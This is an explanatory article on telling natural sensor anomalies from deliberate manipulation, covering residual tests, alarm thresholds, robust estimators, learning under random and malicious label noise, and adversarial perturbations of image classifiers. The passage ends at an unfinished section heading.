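# Telling natural anomalies from adversarial manipulation in sensor data

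## Sensor data, anomalies and their possible causes

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure or voltage, into a number. Power grids, water works, factories, aircraft and weather services collect these numbers from many sensors at regular intervals, and operators or software act on them without inspecting the physical system directly. An anomaly is a reading, or a run of readings, that departs from what the operator has reason to expect. Many methods for detecting anomalies come from quality control and fault diagnosis, where engineers usually suspect chance or wear. Engineers later applied these methods to security. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* points out that a detector used for security must also cope with an adversary.

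### Readings, estimates and residuals

An operator has a list of readings, z, and wants to know the true condition of the system, which engineers call its state, x. The measurement model is the rule that connects the two:

z = h(x) + e

Here h(x) stands for the readings that state x would produce if every instrument were perfect, and e stands for the error. For example, in a water tank with two gauges, the state x is the depth of the water in metres. A float gauge reads the depth directly, so the first entry of h(x) is x. A pressure gauge at the bottom reads about 9.81 kilopascals (kPa) for every metre of water above it, so the second entry is 9.81x. If the water is two metres deep, the gauges should read 2.00 m and 19.62 kPa, plus or minus the error.

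Estimation runs the rule backwards. The operator's software looks for the depth that best fits both readings at once, usually the one that makes the sum of squared errors smallest, with more weight on the more precise gauge. That depth is the estimated state, x̂. The residual is what remains unexplained:

r = z − h(x̂)

Suppose the float gauge reads 2.00 m and the pressure gauge reads 21.58 kPa, which corresponds to 2.20 m. If the two are equally precise, the best estimate is 2.10 m and the residuals, in metres of water, are −0.10 and +0.10. If each gauge's error normally has a standard deviation of about 1 cm, each residual should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 cm. A 10 cm residual is about fourteen times that, so something is wrong, but the residuals do not show which gauge is wrong or why. If both gauges read 20 cm too high, the estimate is also 20 cm too high and both residuals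 stay at zero.

A single gauge gives no residual of this kind, because its reading is then the best estimate of the depth. The check needs a second sensor, or a forecast from earlier readings, for comparison. For example, if the water in a tank was 2.00 m deep a minute ago and a pump adds a centimetre a minute, the depth should now be 2.01 m. *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that use forecasts. They model the readings of an industrial control system over time and treat departures from the model as signs of possibly false readings or commands. Electricity networks compare readings from many sensors with one another. In the conventional test described in *Stealthy data integrity attack identification in smart grid networks*, the alarm goes off when the largest residual reaches a fixed threshold.

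### The threshold and the false-alarm rate

Noise keeps residuals from being exactly zero even when nothing is wrong, so someone has to choose an alarm threshold, the size a residual must exceed to trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings whose residuals exceed this threshold.

The customary limits lie three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side of the centre. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the chance of crossing them as 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in all, if the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). At that rate, a working sensor that takes one reading a second, or 86,400 a day, would produce about 233 false alarms a day, roughly one every six minutes.

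Widening the limit sharply reduces false alarms. At four sigma the same sensor raises five or six a day, and at five sigma about one every twenty days. But a wider limit also lets larger errors go undetected. On a gauge with a sigma of one centimetre, a residual of almost five centimetres raises no alarm at a five-sigma limit. The limit cannot be chosen on statistical grounds alone. NIST calls the usual figure "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to the amount of risk that managers are willing to take.

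The 0.27% figure also assumes that the data follow a bell curve. Suppose an instrument counts an average of 0.8 events per interval, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which is asymmetric. NIST calculates that a count will then exceed the upper three-sigma limit by chance with probability 0.009, rather than the intended 0.001 or so. If each interval lasts one second, that makes nearly 780 false alarms a day.

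Engineers can avoid assuming a particular distribution by setting the threshold from normal data. *Distributed H−/H∞ Attack Detection for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Platoons*, a study of cars that drive in convoy and exchange data, uses 100 simulated runs without an attack. The researchers averaged the squared residual over a sliding five-second window and set the threshold at the level that only 0.5% of the averages exceeded. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.5% whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that normal driving on the road resembles the simulation.

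The absence of an alarm doesn't show that sensor readings are normal, even when nobody is trying to fool the detector. If the first 25 of 30 readings lie above the centre line and the last five lie below it, the operator would want to know why, according to NIST, even if every reading is within the limits.

### Four causes of an odd reading

The first cause is environmental noise, random error whose distribution does not depend on the analysis method. A thermometer in air at a steady 18 °C reads 17.9, 18.1, 18.0 and, rarely, 18.4.

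A fault is an unintended failure or degradation of a component. For example, if the fan that draws air past a thermometer seizes, the housing warms in the sun and the readings gradually rise until someone repairs the fan. Some faults pass without a repair. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) mentions the example of a satellite navigation receiver that gives bad positions inside a tunnel.

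Some anomalies are rare but real events that the instrument measures correctly. For example, when a main bursts, the water in a tank may fall faster than it ever has before. Detectors have trouble with these events because they score readings by how far they depart from what was expected, and a real event can score as high as a false reading. The convoy study reports this problem with its own detector, which responds to a genuine hard manoeuvre by a neighbouring car much as it does to an attack.

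Noise, faults and rare real events all produce natural anomalies, which are unusual readings that nobody intended. The remaining cause is manipulation, a deliberate change to a sensor, its surroundings, its data link or the data from which a detector learns. Manipulation is suspected at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where the temperature had begun its usual decline on the evening of 15 April 2026. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the official thermometer then went from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and the bets on those two days totalled about 1.4 million US dollars.

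Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police. Members of a weather forum guessed at a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the exact cause. The curve alone would not have identified the cause. The drop in humidity fits a source of hot air beside the instrument, but a real gust of warm, dry air could leave a similar trace, because warming air lowers its relative humidity whatever the source of the heat (by about a quarter for a rise of this size). Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint on physical findings about one of its instruments as well as on the data.

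### Where manipulation can enter

The measurement model helps to sort the points of entry, because each of them breaks a different part of it.

- In the sensor's surroundings, someone changes the very thing that the sensor measures, for instance by warming the air around a thermometer. The instrument works, and its reading is correct for the few centimetres of air next to it. The reading is false only as a statement about Paris, and encrypting the data link does nothing to prevent that.
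- At the sensor, someone alters the calibration, the hardware or the built-in software. The true rule is then no longer the h that the operator's software assumes.
- On the data link, someone intercepts the reading z and passes on z + a, where a is whatever number suits the purpose. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists this as a man-in-the-middle attack, next to denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt the network that carries the readings. Malicious software in the control system can falsify readings after they have arrived.
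- In the detector's training data, someone plants examples during the period when the detector is learning what normal readings look like. The learned model or the threshold shifts, and false readings that come later count as normal.

### Anomalous readings and deliberate ones

Whether a reading is anomalous and whether somebody caused it on purpose are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

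| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold** | Natural anomaly: a chance excursion, a stuck gauge, a burst main | Conspicuous manipulation: someone heats a thermometer by five degrees in a few minutes |
| **Score below the threshold** | Ordinary readings, along with faults too small to notice | Stealthy manipulation: someone shifts a tank's level reading by less than the alarm limit |

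A detector that compares a score with a threshold sorts readings into the rows of this table, but an investigator wants to know the column. The naive reading, that an alarm means an attack and no alarm means safety, is correct in the top right and bottom left cells but wrong in the other two.

An incident in Illinois belongs in the top left cell. On 10 November 2011, a state intelligence centre circulated a report of odd behaviour in a public water district's control system. It alleged that an intruder with a Russian internet address had switched the system on and off until a pump burned out. The report leaked to the press. ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial control system security, then visited the site with the FBI's co-operation, interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) describes no evidence of an intrusion,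 no substantiated theft of credentials and no malicious traffic from Russia. The bulletin left the cause of the breakdown open. Nine days later, Carlson's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011) relayed a *Wired* report that attributed the breakdown to worn-out equipment.

The bottom right cell has no such public example because a successful attack sets off no alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe how such an attack could work in an industrial plant. The attacker closely follows the system's expected behaviour and, at each time step, injects just enough false information to get the desired effect. Damage in such a plant comes in degrees, so an attacker can settle for less of it to stay hidden.

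### Why the cause matters

The right response to a false sensor reading depends on its cause. Ahmed and colleagues asked 19 people, among them security researchers and engineers at steel and water plants, how their organisations respond to suspected faults and suspected attacks. For a suspected fault, a maintenance team investigates while the process keeps running. If the fault is serious, the team fits spare parts or switches to a redundant production line. A suspected attack can shut a plant down for hours. An operator who mistakes a worn valve for an attack therefore stops production needlessly, while the opposite mistake lets an attack continue. Yet 18 of the 19 had adopted no measure for telling faults from attacks and had not come across an algorithm that was even nearly reliable at it. The sample is small and the paper presents itself as an opinion piece, so this result is weak evidence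 about industry at large. The gap is plausible, however, because the paper also reports that a statistical detector on a water-distribution test rig could not distinguish a deliberate leak from an accidental one.

The cause of an anomaly also determines how far to trust the other sensors. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) notes that faults obey physical laws and reflect the properties of the equipment, whereas an intelligent adversary designs an attack and need not imitate any natural course of decay. However, *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that some attacks are built to look like faults. If each of the tank's two gauges fails independently on one day in a thousand, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, so an operator who finds one gauge broken can reasonably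 rely on the other. That reasoning no longer holds if an intruder is on the network that carries both readings, because falsifying the second reading takes little extra effort. An operator can deal with a fault by repairing or replacing the bad gauge, but after an attack must also isolate whatever the intruder may have touched and doubt readings that look healthy.

### The threat model

How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, be able to reach and want. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks* credits Teixeira and colleagues with a widely usable way to classify attacks by three kinds of resource: knowledge of the system and its detector, disclosure (the data the attacker can read) and disruption (the data or equipment the attacker can change). An adaptive attacker knows the detector and chooses data with it in mind. *Identifiability-Aware,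 Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* observes that such an attacker will look for the worst case that the limits on access allow.

How much an attacker needs to avoid detection depends on their goal. Someone who wants to win a bet on the day's highest temperature needs only a single brief spike, and the reading only has to stand until the bet pays out. According to Kennedy and colleagues, members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the Paris spike of 6 April, but a bettor still collected 14,000 dollars. No one has shown that this bettor had anything to do with the thermometer. Someone who wants to wear out a pump over several months has a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

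Which sensors the attacker can alter matters just as much. If the attacker can alter only the tank's float gauge, the pressure gauge is a protected sensor, meaning one whose readings the attacker is assumed unable to change. Adding a false 20 cm to the float gauge's reading then produces residuals of 10 cm and an alarm. If the attacker controls the link that carries both readings, the tank has no protected sensor, and adding the same 20 cm to both leaves no residual.

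## How adversarial noise differs from environmental noise

Independent random errors will almost never make both gauges on a water tank read 20 cm too high at the same moment, but someone who controls the data link can do this with every reading.

Environmental noise does not depend on the method of analysis. A gauge's electronics, for example, are equally noisy whether the operator takes a mean or a median. An engineer can therefore study the noise's distribution and then design a method to suit it. Adversarial noise is error that someone chooses, within limits, to make the analysis fail. The engineer has to commit to a method first, and the attacker then looks for the errors that harm its results most.

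In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for machine learning. Benign noise affects all examples in the same way, while an adversary may corrupt different examples in different ways to thwart the learner.

### Average-case and worst-case loss

Engineers also judge methods differently in the two cases. Write T(z) for the answer that a method computes from the readings z, and L for the loss, a measure of how far that answer lies from the true state x (the squared difference, for example). Against environmental noise, what counts is

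average-case loss = E[ L(T(z), x) ]

where E stands for the average over the noise. A method can do badly on some patterns of error and still score well, provided that those patterns are rare. Against an attacker, what counts is

worst-case loss = E[ max L(T(z + a), x) ]

where a is the attacker's change to the readings and the maximum runs over every change that the attacker can make. The ordinary noise is still there, and the attacker adds to it. But it no longer helps that a damaging pattern would be rare by chance, because the attacker will pick it anyway.

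The attacker's budget is the set of changes the attacker can make. It might allow any change to five sensors out of 100, changes to a share of the detector's training examples, or a tiny change to every pixel of an image. Worst-case loss means little without a budget, since an attacker who can replace every reading can produce any answer.

### One hundred sensors and five false ones

If 100 sensors measure the same quantity, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the mean of their readings has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. Averaging over 10,000 independent rounds of measurement reduces this to 0.001. Environmental noise of this kind averages out, so the operator can reach any required accuracy by collecting more data.

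A single false sensor reading can distort an average. *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of someone who wants a building much cooler than its control system is set to keep it and holds a cigarette lighter under one thermometer. The air conditioning responds to the average temperature, and one reading that is hundreds of degrees too high raises the average enough to switch the air conditioning on.

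A three-sigma limit on each reading would catch the lighter. Suppose instead that five of the 100 sensors always report the true value plus 2.5. (This assumes that the attacker knows the true value, as worst-case analyses usually do.) Each false reading is within the limit, but together they make the mean too high by 5 × 2.5/100, or 0.125. This is hard to notice in a single round because it is about the size of the mean's ordinary error. Averaging over 10,000 rounds reduces the random error to about 0.001, but the mean is still 0.125 too high.

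The median does better. It depends on how many readings lie above and below it, so a reading of +2.5 moves it no more than a reading of +2,500 would. With five false readings at the top, the median of all 100 sits a little above the middle of the 95 honest ones. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the largest possible shift as

Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − η)) )

where η is the share of false readings and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For η = 0.05 the shift is 0.066, about half that of the mean, and it doesn't shrink with more rounds either.

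A better formula cannot remove the remaining shift. Suppose the true value is either 0 or 0.132. An attacker can add 5% false readings, on the high side in the first case or the low side in the second, so that the full set of readings has the same distribution in both. Any method must then give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is off by at least 0.066 in one of them.

Whether a shift of 0.066 matters depends on how many rounds the operator averages. Wagner argues that an attacker has gained little if the shift is negligible compared with the random error in the result. In a single round, the median's random error is about 0.125, or about twice the shift. Averaging the medians of 10,000 rounds reduces the random error to about 0.001, less than a fiftieth of the shift.

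This attack is also easy to catch if the operator keeps a record for each sensor. Over 10,000 rounds, a healthy sensor's average should be within a few hundredths of the truth, while the averages of the five false sensors would be off by 2.5. An attacker on the data link could avoid that check by altering a different set of five readings each round. If the attacker can also see the readings first, overwriting the five lowest does the most damage. The mean then shifts by about 0.23 and the median by 0.126, and no single sensor stands out. The operator could still notice unusually many readings near +2.5 and almost none at the low end.

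### Random label errors

Similar limits apply to software that learns a rule from examples. Suppose an engineer wants a rule that predicts from a pump's sensor readings whether it is about to fail. A technician has inspected thousands of pumps and labelled each one healthy or failing. The software, called the learner, has to find a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction ε of future pumps (10% in the examples below).

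Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied learning from randomly mislabeled examples, such as pumps labeled by a technician who sometimes errs. Each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the pump. There may be no rule that fits every label, so the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share d of pumps. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. That happens at a rate of

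d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more of them. At one half, the labels contain no information.

So random mistakes narrow the gap between good and bad rules but do not change their order. With perfect labels, the correct rule disagrees with none of them and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 10%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the figures are 40% and 42%. The number of examples needed to tell two such rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, and therefore as 1/(1 − 2η)². At 40% the learner needs 25 times as many examples as with perfect labels, and at 49% it needs 2,500 times as many. That is expensive, but it works. (The search for the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, though Angluin and Laird found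 a fast method for one important family of rules.)

### Malicious errors

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied a much harsher model, which Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1985. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise an attacker supplies it and may invent both the readings and the label. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

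Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share reaches

η = ε/(1 + ε)

For ε = 10% that is one example in eleven, or about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are two candidate rules for the pumps. According to rule A, a pump that overheats or rattles is failing, and whistling is harmless. According to rule B, a pump that overheats or whistles is failing, and rattling is harmless. Under either rule, 90% of failing pumps overheat and 10% show the other sign. If rule A is correct, the attacker plants examples of whistling pumps with the label "failing". If rule B is correct, the attacker plants rattling ones. When one example in eleven comes from the attacker, the learner sees these shares among the pumps labelled as failing:

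| | Overheating | Rattling | Whistling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule A is correct** | 9/11, genuine | 1/11, genuine | 1/11, planted |
| **Rule B is correct** | 9/11, genuine | 1/11, planted | 1/11, genuine |

The learner sees only the numbers, which are the same in both rows. The attacker does the same with the examples of healthy pumps. A learner that chooses rule A will therefore choose it even when rule B is correct, and will then miss the 10% of failing pumps that whistle. More data won't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same shares. The formula for the limit comes from setting the planted share, η, equal to the genuine share of the disputed sign, (1 − η)ε. An attacker with a larger share can supply genuine examples some of the time.

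The limit rises if the learner can give random answers. A learner that flips a coin whenever a pump rattles or whistles is wrong about only half of those pumps. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a strategy of this type that tolerates corrupted shares up to nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which for ε = 10% is 16.7%, still far below one half.

Adversarial noise also increases the number of examples needed for learning before it makes learning impossible. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that gives fixed answers needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance to the ε/(1 + ε) limit and d now measures how rich the family of rules is. The number of examples needed under random label errors also grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, but that limit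 is 50%, compared with about 9% for adversarial noise.

Learning is still possible well below the limit. For the finite families of rules they study, Kearns and Li show that picking a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements is good enough if less than ε/4 of the examples are corrupted, given enough examples and computing time. If the target error ε is 10%, the corrupted share must be under 2.5%.

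The comparison between 50% and 9% is not entirely fair, because Kearns and Li's attacker can invent whole examples, while Angluin and Laird's technician only gets labels wrong. But an attacker who can only falsify labels can still do serious damage by choosing which ones. Suppose two rules disagree about 10% of pumps, and an attacker flips a random half of the labels in that group, or 5% of all labels. The labels in the group are then equally random whichever rule is correct, so in one of the two cases the learner will misclassify at least 5% of all pumps. If instead 40% of all labels were wrong at random, 60% of the labels in this group would still be right, and with enough data the learner could find the correct rule.

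### Whether the attacker sees the data first

Statisticians have a similar model for corrupted measurements, called Huber contamination. The readings come from a mixture

F = (1 − η)F₀ + ηH

where F₀ is the distribution of honest readings and H can be any distribution at all. The five false sensors correspond to η = 0.05 and an H that always gives the truth plus 2.5. Faults fit the formula too. For example, H could describe gauges that are stuck at zero, so a good fit to this model is no evidence of an attack.

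In Huber's model, the attacker has to choose H before the readings come in. This is called oblivious corruption, and an example is someone miscalibrating gauges before they are installed. In adaptive corruption, the attacker sees the actual readings before deciding what to change, as someone with access to the data link could. Both attackers may know the method of analysis, so both can be adaptive attackers under the threat model, but "adaptive corruption" refers only to having seen the data.

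The formula for worst-case loss given earlier describes adaptive corruption, because the maximum is inside the average and the attacker can pick a different change for each set of readings. For oblivious corruption the maximum goes outside, since the attacker must use one plan for all of them. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give an example where this difference has a large effect. A method counts the ones in a set of fair coin flips and checks whether the count is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 flips, the count is a multiple of 100 about 1% of the time, and an oblivious attacker who slightly biases the coin barely changes that. An attacker who sees the flips can make it a multiple of 100 every time by changing at most 50 of them, or 0.5%.

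Few people would analyse sensor data this way. Blanc, Lange and colleagues also proved that methods that use the data only through averages, known as statistical query algorithms, perform about as well against adaptive corruption as against oblivious corruption of the same kind. For other methods, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that a general remedy works, in which the operator collects many more readings than the method needs and then analyses a random subset. The attacker sees the whole collection but does not know which readings the operator will use, so the attacker cannot tailor the changes to them.

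The remedy needs a lot of data. In Blanc and Valiant's proof, the size of the collection grows with the fourth power of the number of readings the method uses, so a method that uses 100 readings needs a collection of 100 million, before other factors. Smaller collections may well be enough in practice, but some increase is unavoidable. Suppose an operator estimates how many devices are on a network by sampling messages and counting how often the same device appears twice. With a million devices, about a thousand messages are enough against an oblivious attacker who deletes some of them (ignoring logarithmic factors). An adaptive attacker can find and delete the few repeats, and the operator then needs roughly a million messages.

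Other problems have a smaller gap. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares the two kinds of corruption for testing whether the mean of bell-curve data in many dimensions is zero. Blanc and Valiant cite it for cases where n readings are enough against an oblivious attacker but about n^(4/3) are needed against an adaptive one (for example, 1,000 versus roughly 10,000). *The Full Landscape* also reports strong evidence that the gap disappears for methods that run in a reasonable time.

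The equivalence between oblivious and adaptive attackers fails completely only if a reading can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds false points, but not when an adaptive attacker does, no matter how much data the learner has. They call the problem "somewhat contrived". A 16-bit sensor has only 65,536 possible readings, so this result is of little concern to an operator.

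It can matter more whether the attacker may choose which readings to corrupt. In learning theory's malicious model, chance decides which examples the attacker can replace. In the nasty model, the attacker inspects the whole data set and chooses which to replace, as the attacker who overwrote the five lowest readings did. According to Blanc, Huang and colleagues, with 5% corruption the lowest error a learner with fixed answers can guarantee is about 5.3% in the malicious model and 10% in the nasty one.

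The difference can be much larger when computing power is limited. Blanc, Huang and colleagues study the case where the learner knows the distribution of genuine examples in advance. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that for any multiple, such as a thousand, there are problems where an efficient learner tolerates that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise. If the learner has to work for every possible distribution, the two noise models are essentially equivalent.

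### Always assuming the worst

An operator could treat every error as if an attacker had chosen it, without trying to determine its cause. A good argument for this is Wagner's point that a method that withstands malicious readings also withstands random failures. Kearns and Li, who had faults in mind as well as attackers, argue that hardware errors may be rare but can mangle data unpredictably, so it is hard to justify assuming that these errors follow a convenient distribution.

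The price is accuracy on ordinary days. With bell-curve noise and no attacker, the median's variance is π/2 times that of the mean, so the operator needs 157 sensors to get the accuracy that the mean gets from 100. A compromise is to limit how hard any one reading can pull on the estimate. Huber's estimator does this by treating every residual beyond a cut-off as if it lay exactly at the cut-off. It then looks for the central value at which the residuals add up to zero. For 5% contamination, the formula in *Short course on robust statistics* puts the best cut-off at 1.4 standard deviations. The table compares the three methods for the 100 sensors:

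| Method | Extra sensors needed when there is no attack | Long-run shift with five readings at +2.5 | Long-run shift if the five can report anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0.125 | Unlimited |
| Huber's estimator | About 5% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Median | About 57% | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Huber's estimator seems a good choice here because it needs only 5% more sensors to put a firm limit on the damage and provide most of the median's protection. Simple counts are safe because they also limit the damage. Wagner notes that if each sensor can report only zero or one, an attacker with k sensors can change the total by at most k.

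In other cases, assuming the worst does much more harm. If a careless technician gets 40% of the labels wrong at random, Angluin and Laird's method can still learn the correct rule. An engineer who assumed that an attacker had corrupted 40% of the examples would have to throw the data away, because no method would be guaranteed to learn anything useful from it.

The guarantee also depends on the budget. The median can shift by at most 0.066 when 5% of readings are false, 0.32 when 20% are false and 0.97 when 40% are false. Once half are false, the shift has no limit. Faults can exceed the budget as easily as attackers can. If a power surge makes 60 of 100 sensors read high, the median will be high too, even though an attacker controlling five sensors could have shifted it only slightly.

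A method that ignores a minority of sensors also ignores them when they are right. If a pipe bursts next to five of 100 pressure sensors, their readings fall sharply and the other 95 hardly change. The median stays almost the same, just as it would if the five readings were false, so the operator sees almost no sign of the burst.

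## Why chosen perturbations fool image classifiers and random noise of the same size does not

A camera is a sensor that takes many readings at once. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 readings, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier is software that turns these readings into a label, such as "panda". An attacker who can change every reading by a tiny amount can often make the classifier give the wrong label, although random noise of the same size hardly ever does.

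An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and other researchers found that deep neural networks have adversarial examples that people cannot tell apart from the original photograph. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a much simpler classifier has the same weakness, so the weakness does not require the extreme irregularity of deep networks, to which researchers first attributed it.

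### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of readings, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and b is a constant. Suppose each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "panda" while a negative one means "dog". A photograph of a panda scores 10.

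To lower the score, an attacker darkens every reading with a positive weight and brightens every reading with a negative one. Changing each reading by ε lowers the score by 0.01ε per reading, or about 1,505ε across all 150,528. The score reaches zero when ε is 10/1,505, or about 0.0066. Image files usually store each reading as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of two steps per reading is more than enough. For any linear classifier, the smallest per-reading change that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*).

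Suppose that each reading moves by the same 0.0066, but a coin flip decides whether it goes up or down. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. In 150,528 coin flips, the difference between heads and tails is typically about √150,528, or 388. The standard deviation of the change in score is therefore about 388 × 0.01 × 0.0066, or 0.026. The panda's score is 388 standard deviations from zero.

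For random signs to typically move the score by 10, each reading would have to change by about 2.6, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if every reading starts at 0.5 and a random sign pushes each one to 0 or 1, turning the photograph into static, the label changes only about once in eight million draws.

In general, making d aligned changes has a total effect proportional to d, compared with √d for random changes. The attacker's advantage is the ratio of the two, √d, which is about 1.4 for a tank with two gauges, 10 for a network of 100 sensors, and 388 for this photograph.

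The chosen and random perturbations both consist of steps of plus or minus 0.0066, so they can't be told apart by size. They differ only in how the signs of those steps line up with the classifier's weights.

The advantage of chosen perturbations over random noise depends on the classifier using many readings. Franceschi and colleagues point out that if only the first reading has any weight, the problem becomes one-dimensional. The effects of random changes to different readings then can't cancel out, and a random change to the first reading does as much harm as a chosen one of the same size whenever it goes in the wrong direction.

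### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network passes the readings through many layers, so its score is not a weighted sum. The comparison depends on the decision boundary, the set of images on which two labels tie. A linear classifier has a flat boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds for any classifier whose boundary is smooth and nearly flat in the region that matters.

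The size of a change here means its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings. In the panda example, the attacker's change has a length of about 2.6, while a change in a random direction typically needs a length of about 1,000 to reach the boundary where the classifier's label changes. An image has so many readings that a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route to that boundary. Only about 1/√d of the movement, where d is the number of readings, brings the image closer to the boundary.

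Fawzi and colleagues also studied attackers with partial control. Suppose that chance picks m patterns of change and the attacker may combine them in any proportions. With m = 1, this is random noise in a single direction, and the attacker can only turn it up or down. With m = d, the attacker has full control. The smallest change that alters the label is then about

√(d/m) × (the smallest change under full control)

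For the 150,528 readings of the photograph, this gives:

| Random directions the attacker can combine | Length needed, compared with full control |
|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 1 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 1 (random noise) | 388 |

An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times as long, which may still be invisible if the original change was far too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a change built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The number of directions was about 1/228 of d, yet the network mislabeled the altered photograph, which still looked the same as the original.

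The factor of ten describes the total length of the perturbation, so it understates how far individual readings must move. Suppose the attacker controls only 1% of the panda's readings. Each of those 1,505 readings must then move by 0.66 to bring the score to zero, which is 100 times the original 0.0066. The total length is only ten times greater because far fewer readings change. Changes of 0.66 are easy to see, and many readings would reach the limit of their range before moving that far.

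### How flat the boundary has to be

The proof works only if the boundary doesn't curve too sharply. Fawzi and colleagues measure this with the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The flatter the boundary, the larger the ball. For an attacker who can use only 1% of the directions, the proof requires a radius of about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions, it requires at least 750,000 times that distance.

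This is hard to measure for a deep network, so the researchers tested the prediction directly. They used two versions of a small network called LeNet, one for handwritten digits and one for tiny photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, once using only a random set of directions and once using any direction. With 1% of the directions, the theory predicts that the restricted change will be 10 times as large as the unrestricted one. The average ratio was 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, 10.5 for the digits and 11.0 for the tiny photographs.

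The evidence for flatness is more indirect. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks and found that the boundaries were almost straight, except at corners where several labels meet. The curvature they estimated from these slices met the proof's condition when the attacker could use about 0.1% of the directions. That does not cover pure random noise, and neither does the comparison of ratios, which went no lower than 1%.

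Franceschi and colleagues tested random noise on VGG-19 by adding Gaussian noise to the bright pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and increasing it until 15% of the noisy copies changed label. The noise needed was mostly between half and twice √d times the distance to the boundary, although sometimes more for photographs with large white areas. They also rounded the pixel values of 8,000 photographs more and more coarsely, and most photographs kept their label even with 3 bits, which allow eight levels instead of the usual 256. The √d rule thus seems to hold for this network to within a factor of about two.

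*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. A typical network is made of many linear pieces, and the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial example lie on the same piece. The researchers found that the network switches between pieces more often along the direction of a standard attack than along a random direction. This is good evidence that deep networks are not simply linear near an image. It is less of a problem for the √d rule, which needs only a nearly flat boundary, because a boundary with many small bends can still be nearly flat overall.

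### Snow, fog and blur

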